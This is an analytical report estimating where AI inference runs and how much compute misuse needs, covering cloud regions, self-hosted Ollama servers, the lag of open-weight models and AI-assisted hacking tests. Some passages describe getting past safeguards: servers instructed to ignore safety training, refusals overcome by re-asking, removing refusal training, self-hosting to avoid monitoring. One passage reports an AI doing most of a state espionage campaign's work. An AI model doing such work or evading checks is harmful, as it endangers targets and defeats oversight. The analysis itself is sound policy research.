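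Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers three levels. All of them keep stored data in the geography the customer chose, but processing can happen elsewhere, according to Microsoft's *Deployment types*.

| Option | Where a request may be processed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Azure global | Any Azure region that runs the model | Lowest |
| Azure data zone | Any region in the zone (US or EU, with Asia-Pacific added more recently) | 10% above global |
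| Azure regional | The customer's own region or geography | Twice global for reserved capacity |
| Bedrock global | Any commercial AWS region | About 10% below geographic |
| Bedrock geographic | A fixed list of regions in one area | Standard |

The Azure prices come from Directions on Microsoft (2024) and may have changed since. The Bedrock discount comes from *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测* (chaosreload, 2026), an engineer's write-up of his own tests. On these figures, a customer with a $10,000 monthly bill would save around $1,000 a month by letting either company choose the country. Customers with no legal reason to refuse will probably accept.

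Even the stricter options allow requests to move between locations. If a German company uses the EU data zone, its requests may be processed in any member state. Timewell, quoting a newer version of Microsoft's terms, notes that regional requests may move between regions of the same geography.

A customer's address and the location of its stored data are poor evidence of where its inference runs. A bank in Frankfurt could keep its records in Germany while its inference runs in Virginia. Only the provider can tell, because it picks the region for each request.

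### Counting sites by country

The best-known attempt to map these sites is *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, from the University of Oxford. In October 2023, they went through the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the US, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China) and recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. The rows below group their country figures.

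| Location | All regions | With AI chips | With H100 (newest) | With A100 | With V100 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| EU | 34 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Everywhere else | 90 | 41 | 0 | 13 | 36 |
| Total | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

A region can appear in several of the chip columns. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" whose older chips are mainly useful for inference, and a "Compute Desert" that has no public cloud AI chips and includes most countries.

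The OECD's summary of the same pilot also includes the number 101, but there it happens to be the total number of cloud regions in OECD member countries, with or without AI chips.

The Oxford team repeated the census in 2025 with nine companies, adding three from Europe. They found 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (The Decoder gives 32 countries). The US had 26 of the 132, China had 22 and the EU had 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training, and nine had chips suited only to inference.

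Those labels don't show where inference happens. Chips that can train a model can also run it, and most of the world's inference probably runs in the "Compute North". An inference-only country may not be able to run a frontier model. OECD's *AI compute*, which now maintains a similar census, puts Nvidia's T4 chip, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, in the inference-only tier. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 175 T4s or 35 H100s, leaving no room for users' conversations.

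The larger weakness is that a census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a dozen H100s counts the same as one with 100,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to fill the gap by interviewing ten experts, including three from the cloud companies, but none would or could give numbers. The experts agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, the table understates the American lead.

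### Weighing the sites by compute

Estimates based on computing capacity confirm this. Epoch AI tracks AI chips across borders using customs records and adds China's own production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In the 2023 census, China had more regions with AI chips than the US. But China's chips are weaker as well as fewer. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the compute, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

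The American share of new compute was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Applying Epoch AI's country shares to the projected 31 million H100e sold by the end of June would put 22 or 23 million in the United States, 3 million in China and between 5 and 6 million in all other countries.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting them could add a lot to China's total but would change the American share very little.

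Studies of individual sites give a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the US and 15% in China. It also notes that many of these systems are available remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025, according to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

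Such databases also list planned sites, and counting those as if they were running produces impossible totals. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* says the US has 39.7 million H100e, about twice what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Its power figure of 19.8 gigawatts implies about 2,000 H100e per megawatt, but a site full of Blackwell chips has only about 1,210. The total must include unbuilt data centres that would use chips not yet on sale.

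### Small sites and national projects

Cloudflare and Akamai built networks of servers in hundreds of cities to deliver websites quickly, and both now sell inference from some of those sites. Running inference 50 km from the user removes nearly all the network delay, which helps with voice and with small models that answer in a fraction of a second. Their capacity at these sites is probably tiny. A single company with 16 H100e in each of 300 cities would have 4,800, less than 0.02% of the 31 million, and none of its sites could hold Kimi K3.

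National projects could shift more compute. The Decoder reports that governments in India, Brazil and the EU are paying for local data centres. Cassava Technologies plans five in Africa, with support from Nvidia and Google, and expects them to meet only a fraction of the continent's needs. China is building data centres at home, partly with its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

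The Gulf states have the money and energy to build on a larger scale. In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none of which offered the chips the Oxford team tracked. A one-gigawatt site, the size OpenAI and its Emirati partners announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025, would hold about 1.2 million H100e if it used Blackwell chips. That is about 4% of the compute operating worldwide in September 2026, a share that will shrink while the site is under construction.

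*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building competing infrastructure instead of negotiating with suppliers together, which weakens both. The Decoder notes that the Emirates have also had to keep out Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia and Microsoft products. War is a further risk. Damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia and Europe. In April, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't stop the worldwide expansion.

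### Who runs the sites abroad

A few companies can run sites in many countries. In the 2025 census, American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 regions were in the US, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58%. Chinese companies ran at least 17 outside China. Foreign companies ran at least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU.

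*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of individual projects, gives a similar figure. It searched public sources for data-centre projects in 193 countries other than the US and found 775, built or planned, worth $360 billion in total. It also recorded the nationality of the company that ran each site or sold cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, so on average each was worth about four times as much as the other projects. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value, while domestic companies operated 19% by value.

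The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the latest national projects, and investment is a rough proxy for compute. The team could not identify an operator for over half of the projects, which account for 25% of the AI value. Some of the unidentified operators are probably local companies too small to make the news, and others may be American.

Richardson and colleagues collected these nationalities because nationality can give a government authority over a site abroad. International law allows a state to regulate what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and to regulate its citizens and companies wherever they operate (the nationality principle). Both the US and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held abroad.

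Combining the two principles gives a rough estimate of the share of compute the US government can claim. The US has 72% of the compute supplied since 2022, and countries other than the US and China have about 18%. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the US government can claim a further 10%, for a total of 82%. If the unidentified operators are American as often as the identified ones, the total is 85%. China can claim about 10% by territory and a little more through its companies' regions abroad.

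Other governments control their territory but have few domestic companies that run data centres. The Oxford team counted a country as most sovereign when domestic companies run the data centres there, and only the US, China and a handful of European countries qualified in its census. Including small local providers outside the census would add a few more countries.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about this. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how the large American providers promise to keep European data in Europe. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products can give a country more control over infrastructure and data, but often just rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers. A German ministry using an American provider's service would know that its data stayed in Germany, but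 the provider would still be subject to American law.

Several governments may have a claim over one request. Suppose a Brazilian company uses a global profile on Bedrock, which sends its request to Ireland. Ireland has authority over the building, the US over Amazon, and Brazil over the customer. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates, or a treaty requires it. If Ireland ordered the site to stop processing such requests, Amazon could route them to another country, but an American order to Amazon would apply in every region.

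## Estimating what runs outside the large clouds

An order to a cloud company would not affect a hospital that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own server. To estimate how much inference happens on such machines, an analyst needs to know which models the hardware can run, how those models compare with the best closed ones, and how many people use them.

"Outside the large clouds" here means on hardware that no cloud company or large AI developer operates, such as a firm's own servers, a university cluster, a home computer or a phone. Self-hosting is broader because it also includes people who rent a machine from a cloud company and install a model on it themselves. Those machines are inside the clouds, but no API provider handles the requests.

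### Memory and speed

Two formulas show whether a machine can run a model and how fast:

memory needed ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

top speed for one user ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Working memory holds the intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from memory each second.

Most people who run models locally compress each parameter to about 4 bits, or half a byte, which lowers quality a little. The files are slightly larger than half a byte per parameter because these formats keep some numbers at higher precision. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a paper that proposes a standard for running AI on local machines, gives 38 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 35 GB at exactly half a byte each. The examples here add 5% to the half-byte size.

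Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, is about the right size for a phone. Its parameters take 2.1 GB. It stores about 150 kilobytes for each token, so an 8,000-token conversation adds 1.2 GB, for a total of 3.3 GB. A good phone has 8 GB or more of memory, shared with everything else running. If the phone reads 60 GB a second, the model can write at most 29 tokens a second.

A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and reads about 1,800 GB a second from it. The parameters of Qwen3.6 27B, a 2026 model, take up 14.2 GB, so the card could generate up to 127 tokens a second with plenty of memory left for long documents.

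A model with about a trillion parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, takes about 525 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. That is too much for any one chip, but eight H100s have 640 GB in total. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so it reads about 17 GB per token. If the eight chips each hold some of the model's layers and work one after another, a single user gets at most about 200 tokens a second. Renting the eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour. Buying them at Nvidia's Hopper prices would cost $200,000 to $240,000, not including the rest of the server.

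The same model can run without AI chips. A server with 768 GB of ordinary memory and a memory bandwidth of 500 GB a second could generate up to 30 tokens a second. But it would take about 11 minutes to read a 50,000-token document if its processors perform 5 trillion operations a second.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Hardware | Top speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB | Phone | 29 tokens a second |
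| Qwen3.6 27B | 14.2 GB | 14.2 GB | One gaming card | 127 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 525 GB | 17 GB | Eight H100s | about 200 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 525 GB | 17 GB | Server without AI chips | 30 |

Larger open-weight models are harder to host. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1,470 GB of memory at 4 bits each. That needs 19 H100s, which means three eight-GPU servers. A medium-sized company could afford those servers, but few individuals could.

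These ceilings are for one user at a time, and real speeds are lower. A laptop with one user also lacks a data centre's advantage of batching many requests. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared local and data-centre chips on the same models, running one query at a time, which removes this advantage. The data-centre chips still gave at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. Local inference therefore tends to cost more per token, and most people who choose it probably have another reason, such as privacy, working offline, or wanting a model that nobody else can change or withdraw.

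### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in months, by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. In June 2026, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. When closed models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

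Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks, shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch reported three months and 7 points, so the lag hasn't changed much by this measure. An average over benchmarks can hide larger gaps on particular skills, and it can overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers tune them to well-known tests.

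Models that fit on a single gaming card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in late July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months earlier, in December 2024. The best closed model in July, Grok 4, scored 68. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

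This estimate is now more than a year old. If it still held, a gaming card in November 2026 could match the best closed models released between November 2025 and May 2026. May 2026 seems too recent, at least for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model of any size 6–7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and open-weight models that fit on one card must be at least that far behind.

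In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, did worse on the networks than on the short tasks.

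AISI gives less weight to the network results because it ran fewer of those tests and no defenders tried to stop the attacks. It did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It cautions that the narrower gap may not last, because two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

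| What was compared | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, open-weight models of any size (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months | Gaps on particular skills |
| Several benchmarks, models that fit one gaming card (Epoch AI, August 2025) | 6–12 months | Everything released since; tuning to benchmarks |
| Hacking tests (AISI, July 2026) | 4–7 months | Other skills; networks with active defenders |
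| Hacking benchmarks (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | Other skills |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months | Anything beyond 60 photos of three builds |

Developers hold some models back from general sale, so the lag behind the best models that exist is longer than the lag behind the best models the public can buy.

For ordinary work, a lag of several months may not matter. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token on about a million single questions, half of them real requests to ChatGPT. Local models answered 88.7% successfully when the best one was picked for each question, and the best single model answered 71.4%. For the ChatGPT requests, a local model also counted as successful if it matched or beat Qwen3-235B, which is an open-weight model and not one of the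 best closed ones. The result supports the idea that much everyday inference could move to local machines, but it doesn't show how much has moved.

### Scanning the internet for self-hosted servers

Outsiders can detect some self-hosted models over the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, has no password by default, and some common ways of installing it leave it open to the internet. Anyone who connects to such a machine can list its installed models and run them.

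In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers on all but three days from February 2025 to February 2026. The scans tried Ollama's usual port on every address in IPv4, the older and more common of the internet's two address systems, and requested the version and list of models from each Ollama server that replied. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 were live on the last day. The median address appeared on five days, and 26% appeared on just one.

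The yearly total overstates the number of servers because addresses change. An internet provider may give a home computer a new address, and a company may rent a cloud machine for only an afternoon. The daily count is a much better measure of how many servers are running at once.

A separate scan by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys shows the same pattern. *Silent Brothers*, the SentinelLABS report on the scan, counts 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days, about 23,000 of which produced most of the observations. More than a third appeared only once. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,012 exposed services by including other programs, such as ComfyUI, which people mostly use to generate images. One machine can run many services, and in one case 6,206 services shared two addresses.

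Most exposed servers seem to run small models. In the scan by Xu and colleagues, the most common model was SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters and a 271 MB file, about what the formula gives at two bytes per parameter. SentinelLABS found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of servers, and that 72% of the compressed formats it saw were 4-bit. Some of the servers may not be in use. The most common version of Ollama was from 2024 and had a well-known security hole. Xu and colleagues think people set up machines and neglect them, but some could be decoys that security researchers use to attract hackers.

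If all 16,059 exposed servers ran an H100 around the clock, they would account for less than 0.2% of the 9 million H100e used for inference in the middle estimate for the end of 2025. Most of them surely have much less than an H100, so their true share is surely lower.

However, a scan can only find servers that are open to the internet. Xu and colleagues note that theirs misses machines behind firewalls or a login page, those using the newer address system (IPv6), and those that use a different port. Companies that protect their networks properly don't show up, so a scan is most likely to miss the largest and best-run servers. It can't rule out that self-hosted servers make up a tenth of the world's inference. If the average self-hosted server has 0.2 H100e, that would take 4.5 million of them, or about 280 for every one that the scan found.

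Scans show that many self-hosted models run on rented machines. In the scan by Xu and colleagues, ten hosting companies, led by Alibaba Cloud and Akamai, accounted for 47% of the observations, and Amazon for under 2%. In the 2025 count of 320,012 services, Amazon alone hosted 28%. The gap may arise partly because the two studies cover different programs and a cloud customer can start thousands of short-lived services. SentinelLABS puts about a third of the servers it studied on the largest clouds and another third on home and telecom networks, but classifying the same addresses differently puts 56% on the networks of phone and internet companies. Nearly a fifth had no clear owner.

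### Servers that organisations own

Chip ownership gives a better upper limit on what organisations run for themselves. Owners other than the hyperscalers and Chinese companies held about 3.8 million of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, a little under a quarter. SpaceX had about 0.6 million. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and all other firms, universities and governments outside China held the remaining 3.2 million.

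Specialist clouds probably own most of the 3.2 million H100e, because they buy in bulk and rent to the largest developers. If other organisations own a quarter, they have 0.8 million. If 60% of that goes to inference, the middle share assumed earlier for this part of the industry, they use about 0.48 million for inference. That estimate falls to 0.19 million if they own a tenth of the total and rises to 0.96 million if they own half.

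As a rough check, 0.8 million H100e at $25,000 each would have cost $20 billion, which thousands of large organisations could have spent over several years. Server makers' sales figures would be a poor measure of on-premises capacity (servers in the buyer's own building), because companies such as Dell sell AI servers to specialist clouds and SpaceX as well as to ordinary firms. Counting all those sales would include capacity that belongs in the cloud total. The figures would also miss older servers that firms have put to new use.

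Surveys of firms can also mislead if readers take the share of companies that run AI on their own servers for the share of inference done there. If 40% of companies say they run some AI on their own servers, and those companies do a tenth of their inference there, the servers handle only 4% of all the companies' inference, assuming the companies are of similar size.

Surveys of which models firms use are more helpful. In Menlo Ventures' survey at the end of 2025, developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 12% of enterprise use of language models. Most of the open-weight models that firms run come from those other developers. If half of that 12% ran on firms' own servers and the rest through API providers or rented machines, on-premises use would be about 6%. This is close to the estimate above of 0.48 million H100e, or 5% of the inference total, but the agreement is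 weak evidence because both figures depend on a guess about how much is on-premises. The survey also covers only language models, while firms use their own servers for tasks such as detecting fraud or inspecting factory parts.

### Phones and home computers

Adding up the compute in personal devices gives a very large but misleading total. Companies sell more than a billion smartphones a year, and a growing share can run a small language model. If 500 million phones and laptops can each do 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, each counts as 0.02 H100e, and together they come to about 10 million H100e. That is well over half of the capacity operating in the world's data centres at the end of 2025.

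These devices spend almost none of their time on language models. If each one writes 2,000 tokens a day at 29 tokens a second, it runs a model for 69 seconds, or 0.08% of the day. Weighted by time in use, the 500 million devices come to about 8,000 H100e. They would write a trillion tokens a day, about 1% of what Google processed in May 2026. On the assumptions used earlier for Google, data-centre chips could write that many with fewer than 1,000 H100e, because they batch requests. Phones also use AI for photographs, speech and face recognition, which may take more of their time than language models, but these uses have little to do with frontier inference.

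Home computers with gaming cards do more per person. A top card has roughly 0.4 H100e of peak speed. If 5 million people each ran a model for an hour a day on such a card, they would use about 83,000 H100e on average. Nobody publishes a reliable count of such users, and many have weaker machines. Epoch AI's count of data-centre chips leaves out gaming cards and phones, so this inference has to be added to the industry total.

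### A range for the share

The table combines these estimates for the end of 2025. For China, it assumes that organisations other than the large technology companies own 5%, 10% or 20% of the country's 0.8 million operating H100e and use half of them for inference. The home-computer row assumes 1, 5 or 15 million people. The high case for phones assumes ten times the use in the example.

| Inference outside the large clouds (million H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
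|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations' own servers, outside China | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Organisations' own servers, in China | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Home computers | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Phones and laptops | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| Share of all inference | 2.5% | 7% | 15% |

The largest uncertainty is how the 3.2 million H100e are split between specialist clouds and other organisations. If CoreWeave and its competitors published their fleet sizes on the same basis, an analyst could subtract them from that total and narrow the range considerably.

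The estimate leaves out self-hosted models on rented machines. If organisations rent as much capacity for self-hosting as they own, the share of inference with no API provider involved rises from 7% to about 12%. The cloud company would know who rented those machines but would not normally see the prompts.

The share of frontier inference that runs outside the large clouds depends on which models count as frontier. If only the best closed models count, the share is close to zero, because their developers do not let anyone download them. There are small exceptions, since Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run in their own data centres, and a thief could steal a model's parameters.

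If the largest open-weight models count as frontier, the share is higher but still small. Suppose a tenth of the inference capacity on organisations' own servers runs models of that size, and half of the five largest developers' inference capacity runs frontier models. That gives 52,000 H100e on organisations' own servers and 1.4 million at the developers, a share of about 4% for the servers. The share falls below 1% if the tenth is lowered to 2%, and rises to about 13% if the tenth is raised to a fifth and the high estimate for organisations' servers is used. These proportions are guesses, but the low end seems more likely, because a company that wants a trillion-parameter model only occasionally would leave eight expensive chips idle most of the time and would pay less to use an API provider.

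### Why a small share can still matter

A 7% share is still about 600,000 H100e, and one person needs very little of it. Eight H100s can hold Kimi K2.5, and they make up less than a millionth of the capacity the world used for inference at the end of 2025. At 5–10% of their peak speed, they could generate one to two billion tokens a day. AISI limited each of its simulated attacks to 100 million tokens.

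People planning harm may also be more likely than other users to self-host. Suppose 93% of inference runs on services that a regulator can monitor. If 100 people planning harm choose their service as other users do, the regulator can monitor 93 of them. If half of them self-host to avoid being noticed, it can monitor only 50. Some will use monitored services anyway, out of carelessness or because closed models are more capable. Self-hosting is most attractive when an open-weight model can already do the job. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

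Some of these users may not need hardware of their own, because a stranger could send work to an unprotected server while its owner paid for the electricity. The traffic would appear to come from the owner's address. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable Ollama servers that were online 87% of the time on average. Nearly half of all the servers in its scan advertised that their models could use tools, which may include running code or contacting other systems. SentinelLABS also found 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. That count is a minimum, since many servers don't reveal their instructions.

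A developer that serves its own model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the parameters, as AISI notes. Anyone can then copy the files, undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and run the model in private. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

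Self-hosters depend on only a few developers of open-weight models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three highest-ranked model families in the SentinelLABS scan, however it weighted the servers. Before release, their developers can therefore influence what most of these machines can do, but they have no control over how people use the models afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the consumer-card lag that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The benchmark evidence makes that plausible for many skills, but it is less certain for the capabilities that worry governments most, because the estimate predates the jumps of April 2026. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If its estimate of 4 to 7 months held for those jumps, open-weight models would match Mythos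 Preview and GPT-5.5 at hacking between August and November 2026. A lag of a full year would give defenders until April 2027.

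## Estimating how much inference a high-consequence misuse needs

Roughly 600,000 H100e may run inference outside the large clouds. Whether that is enough to cause serious harm depends on how many tokens the harm takes. A person who asks a model for advice uses few tokens, because people read and act slowly. An operation carried out by autonomous agents uses tokens for as long as it lasts. The number of tokens used for mass persuasion or fraud grows with the number of people reached.

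There seems to be no public token count for a misuse that killed people or caused very large damage. The evidence comes from a laboratory trial, simulated attacks, smaller real incidents and studies of persuasion.

### From tokens to chip-hours

If chips average 1,000 tokens a second each over the day (about a third of the middle estimate for Google's chips), an operation that uses 10 billion tokens would need 10 million chip-seconds, or about 2,800 chip-hours. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 provided 384 million chip-hours a day, so the operation would use about 0.0007% of one day's capacity.

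Throughput is the least certain number in this calculation, so the table varies it by a factor of ten in each direction. The price is the illustrative $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

| Tokens a second per chip | Chip-hours for 10 billion tokens | Share of one day of 16 million chips | Cost | Chips needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27,800 | 0.007% | $56,000 | 1,160 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 0.0007% | $5,600 | 116 |
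| 10,000 | 280 | 0.00007% | $560 | 12 |

A very large model that serves few requests at a time would be near the top row. Agents should be near the bottom, because most of what they process is cached input. Under the middle assumptions for Google, a chip could handle about 18,000 tokens a second for the 20-step agent described earlier.

The tenfold error in either direction hardly affects the comparison with the world's chips, but it greatly changes how many chips someone would have to rent. Finishing in a day would take 12 chips at one extreme and more than a thousand at the other. Allowing a month reduces the larger number to 39. The model also has to fit in memory, which sets a minimum number of chips. Kimi K2.5 needs eight H100s, which would take about two weeks to process 10 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens a second each.

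### Advice to one person

The best evidence on advice comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials and stood in for steps in producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

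Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

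The participants used very little inference. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. At 1,000 tokens a second, one chip would produce the heaviest user's total in 23 minutes. Those tokens would cost $1.40 at the average market price of 99 cents per million, or $70 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1's output. If all 77 participants had used as much as the heaviest user, they would have needed 30 chip-hours in total.

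On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to test, participants who used more tokens did no better than those who used fewer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, though the trial did not measure this. Both arms of the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Models have improved since August 2025, and the participants could use them only during sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

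The token count is less uncertain than the success rate because human reading speed limits it. At 250 words a minute for eight hours every day, a person would read about 60 million tokens of a model's answers in a year, which would take 16 chip-hours to generate. If the model also wrote 100 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the person read, a year's use would take about 1,600 chip-hours, which 70 chips could supply in a day. A much more helpful model could therefore give far more dangerous advice without using enough compute to stand out.

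### Autonomous operations

AISI's simulated attacks are the best-measured cases of agents working alone. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

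AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10.

If every attempt had used its full token budget, the original version of Mythos Preview would have used 1 billion tokens to get three successes, or about 330 million each. The newer version would have used about 170 million each. That is roughly 93 and 46 chip-hours per success, so four chips could produce one success in a day. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, where an attack might need many more tokens or fail at any budget.

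The tests were also cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives costs for shorter, single hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests, paid from under $1 to nearly $100 per attempt.

If AISI's most expensive attempt used all 100 million of its tokens, it cost about $1.20 per million. At that price, 10 attempts at the network simulation would cost $1,200, or $400 per success for a model that succeeds three times in ten. The newest models cost more. At Fable 5.1's output rate, the 100 million tokens of one attempt would cost $5,000, but that estimate is certainly too high because most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper.

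AI agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. As a rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work.

The last step of that rule looks high. No model finished the 20-hour simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour and 60 million for a 40-hour week. AISI fits a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If that exponent describes how token use grows with human time, 40 times as much human work needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens, which would raise a few million tokens to perhaps 100 million. But a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a software project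 that would have taken an engineer weeks, so a billion tokens for a week of skilled work is a reasonable high estimate.

Real operations target many organisations at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests at a rate of several per second.

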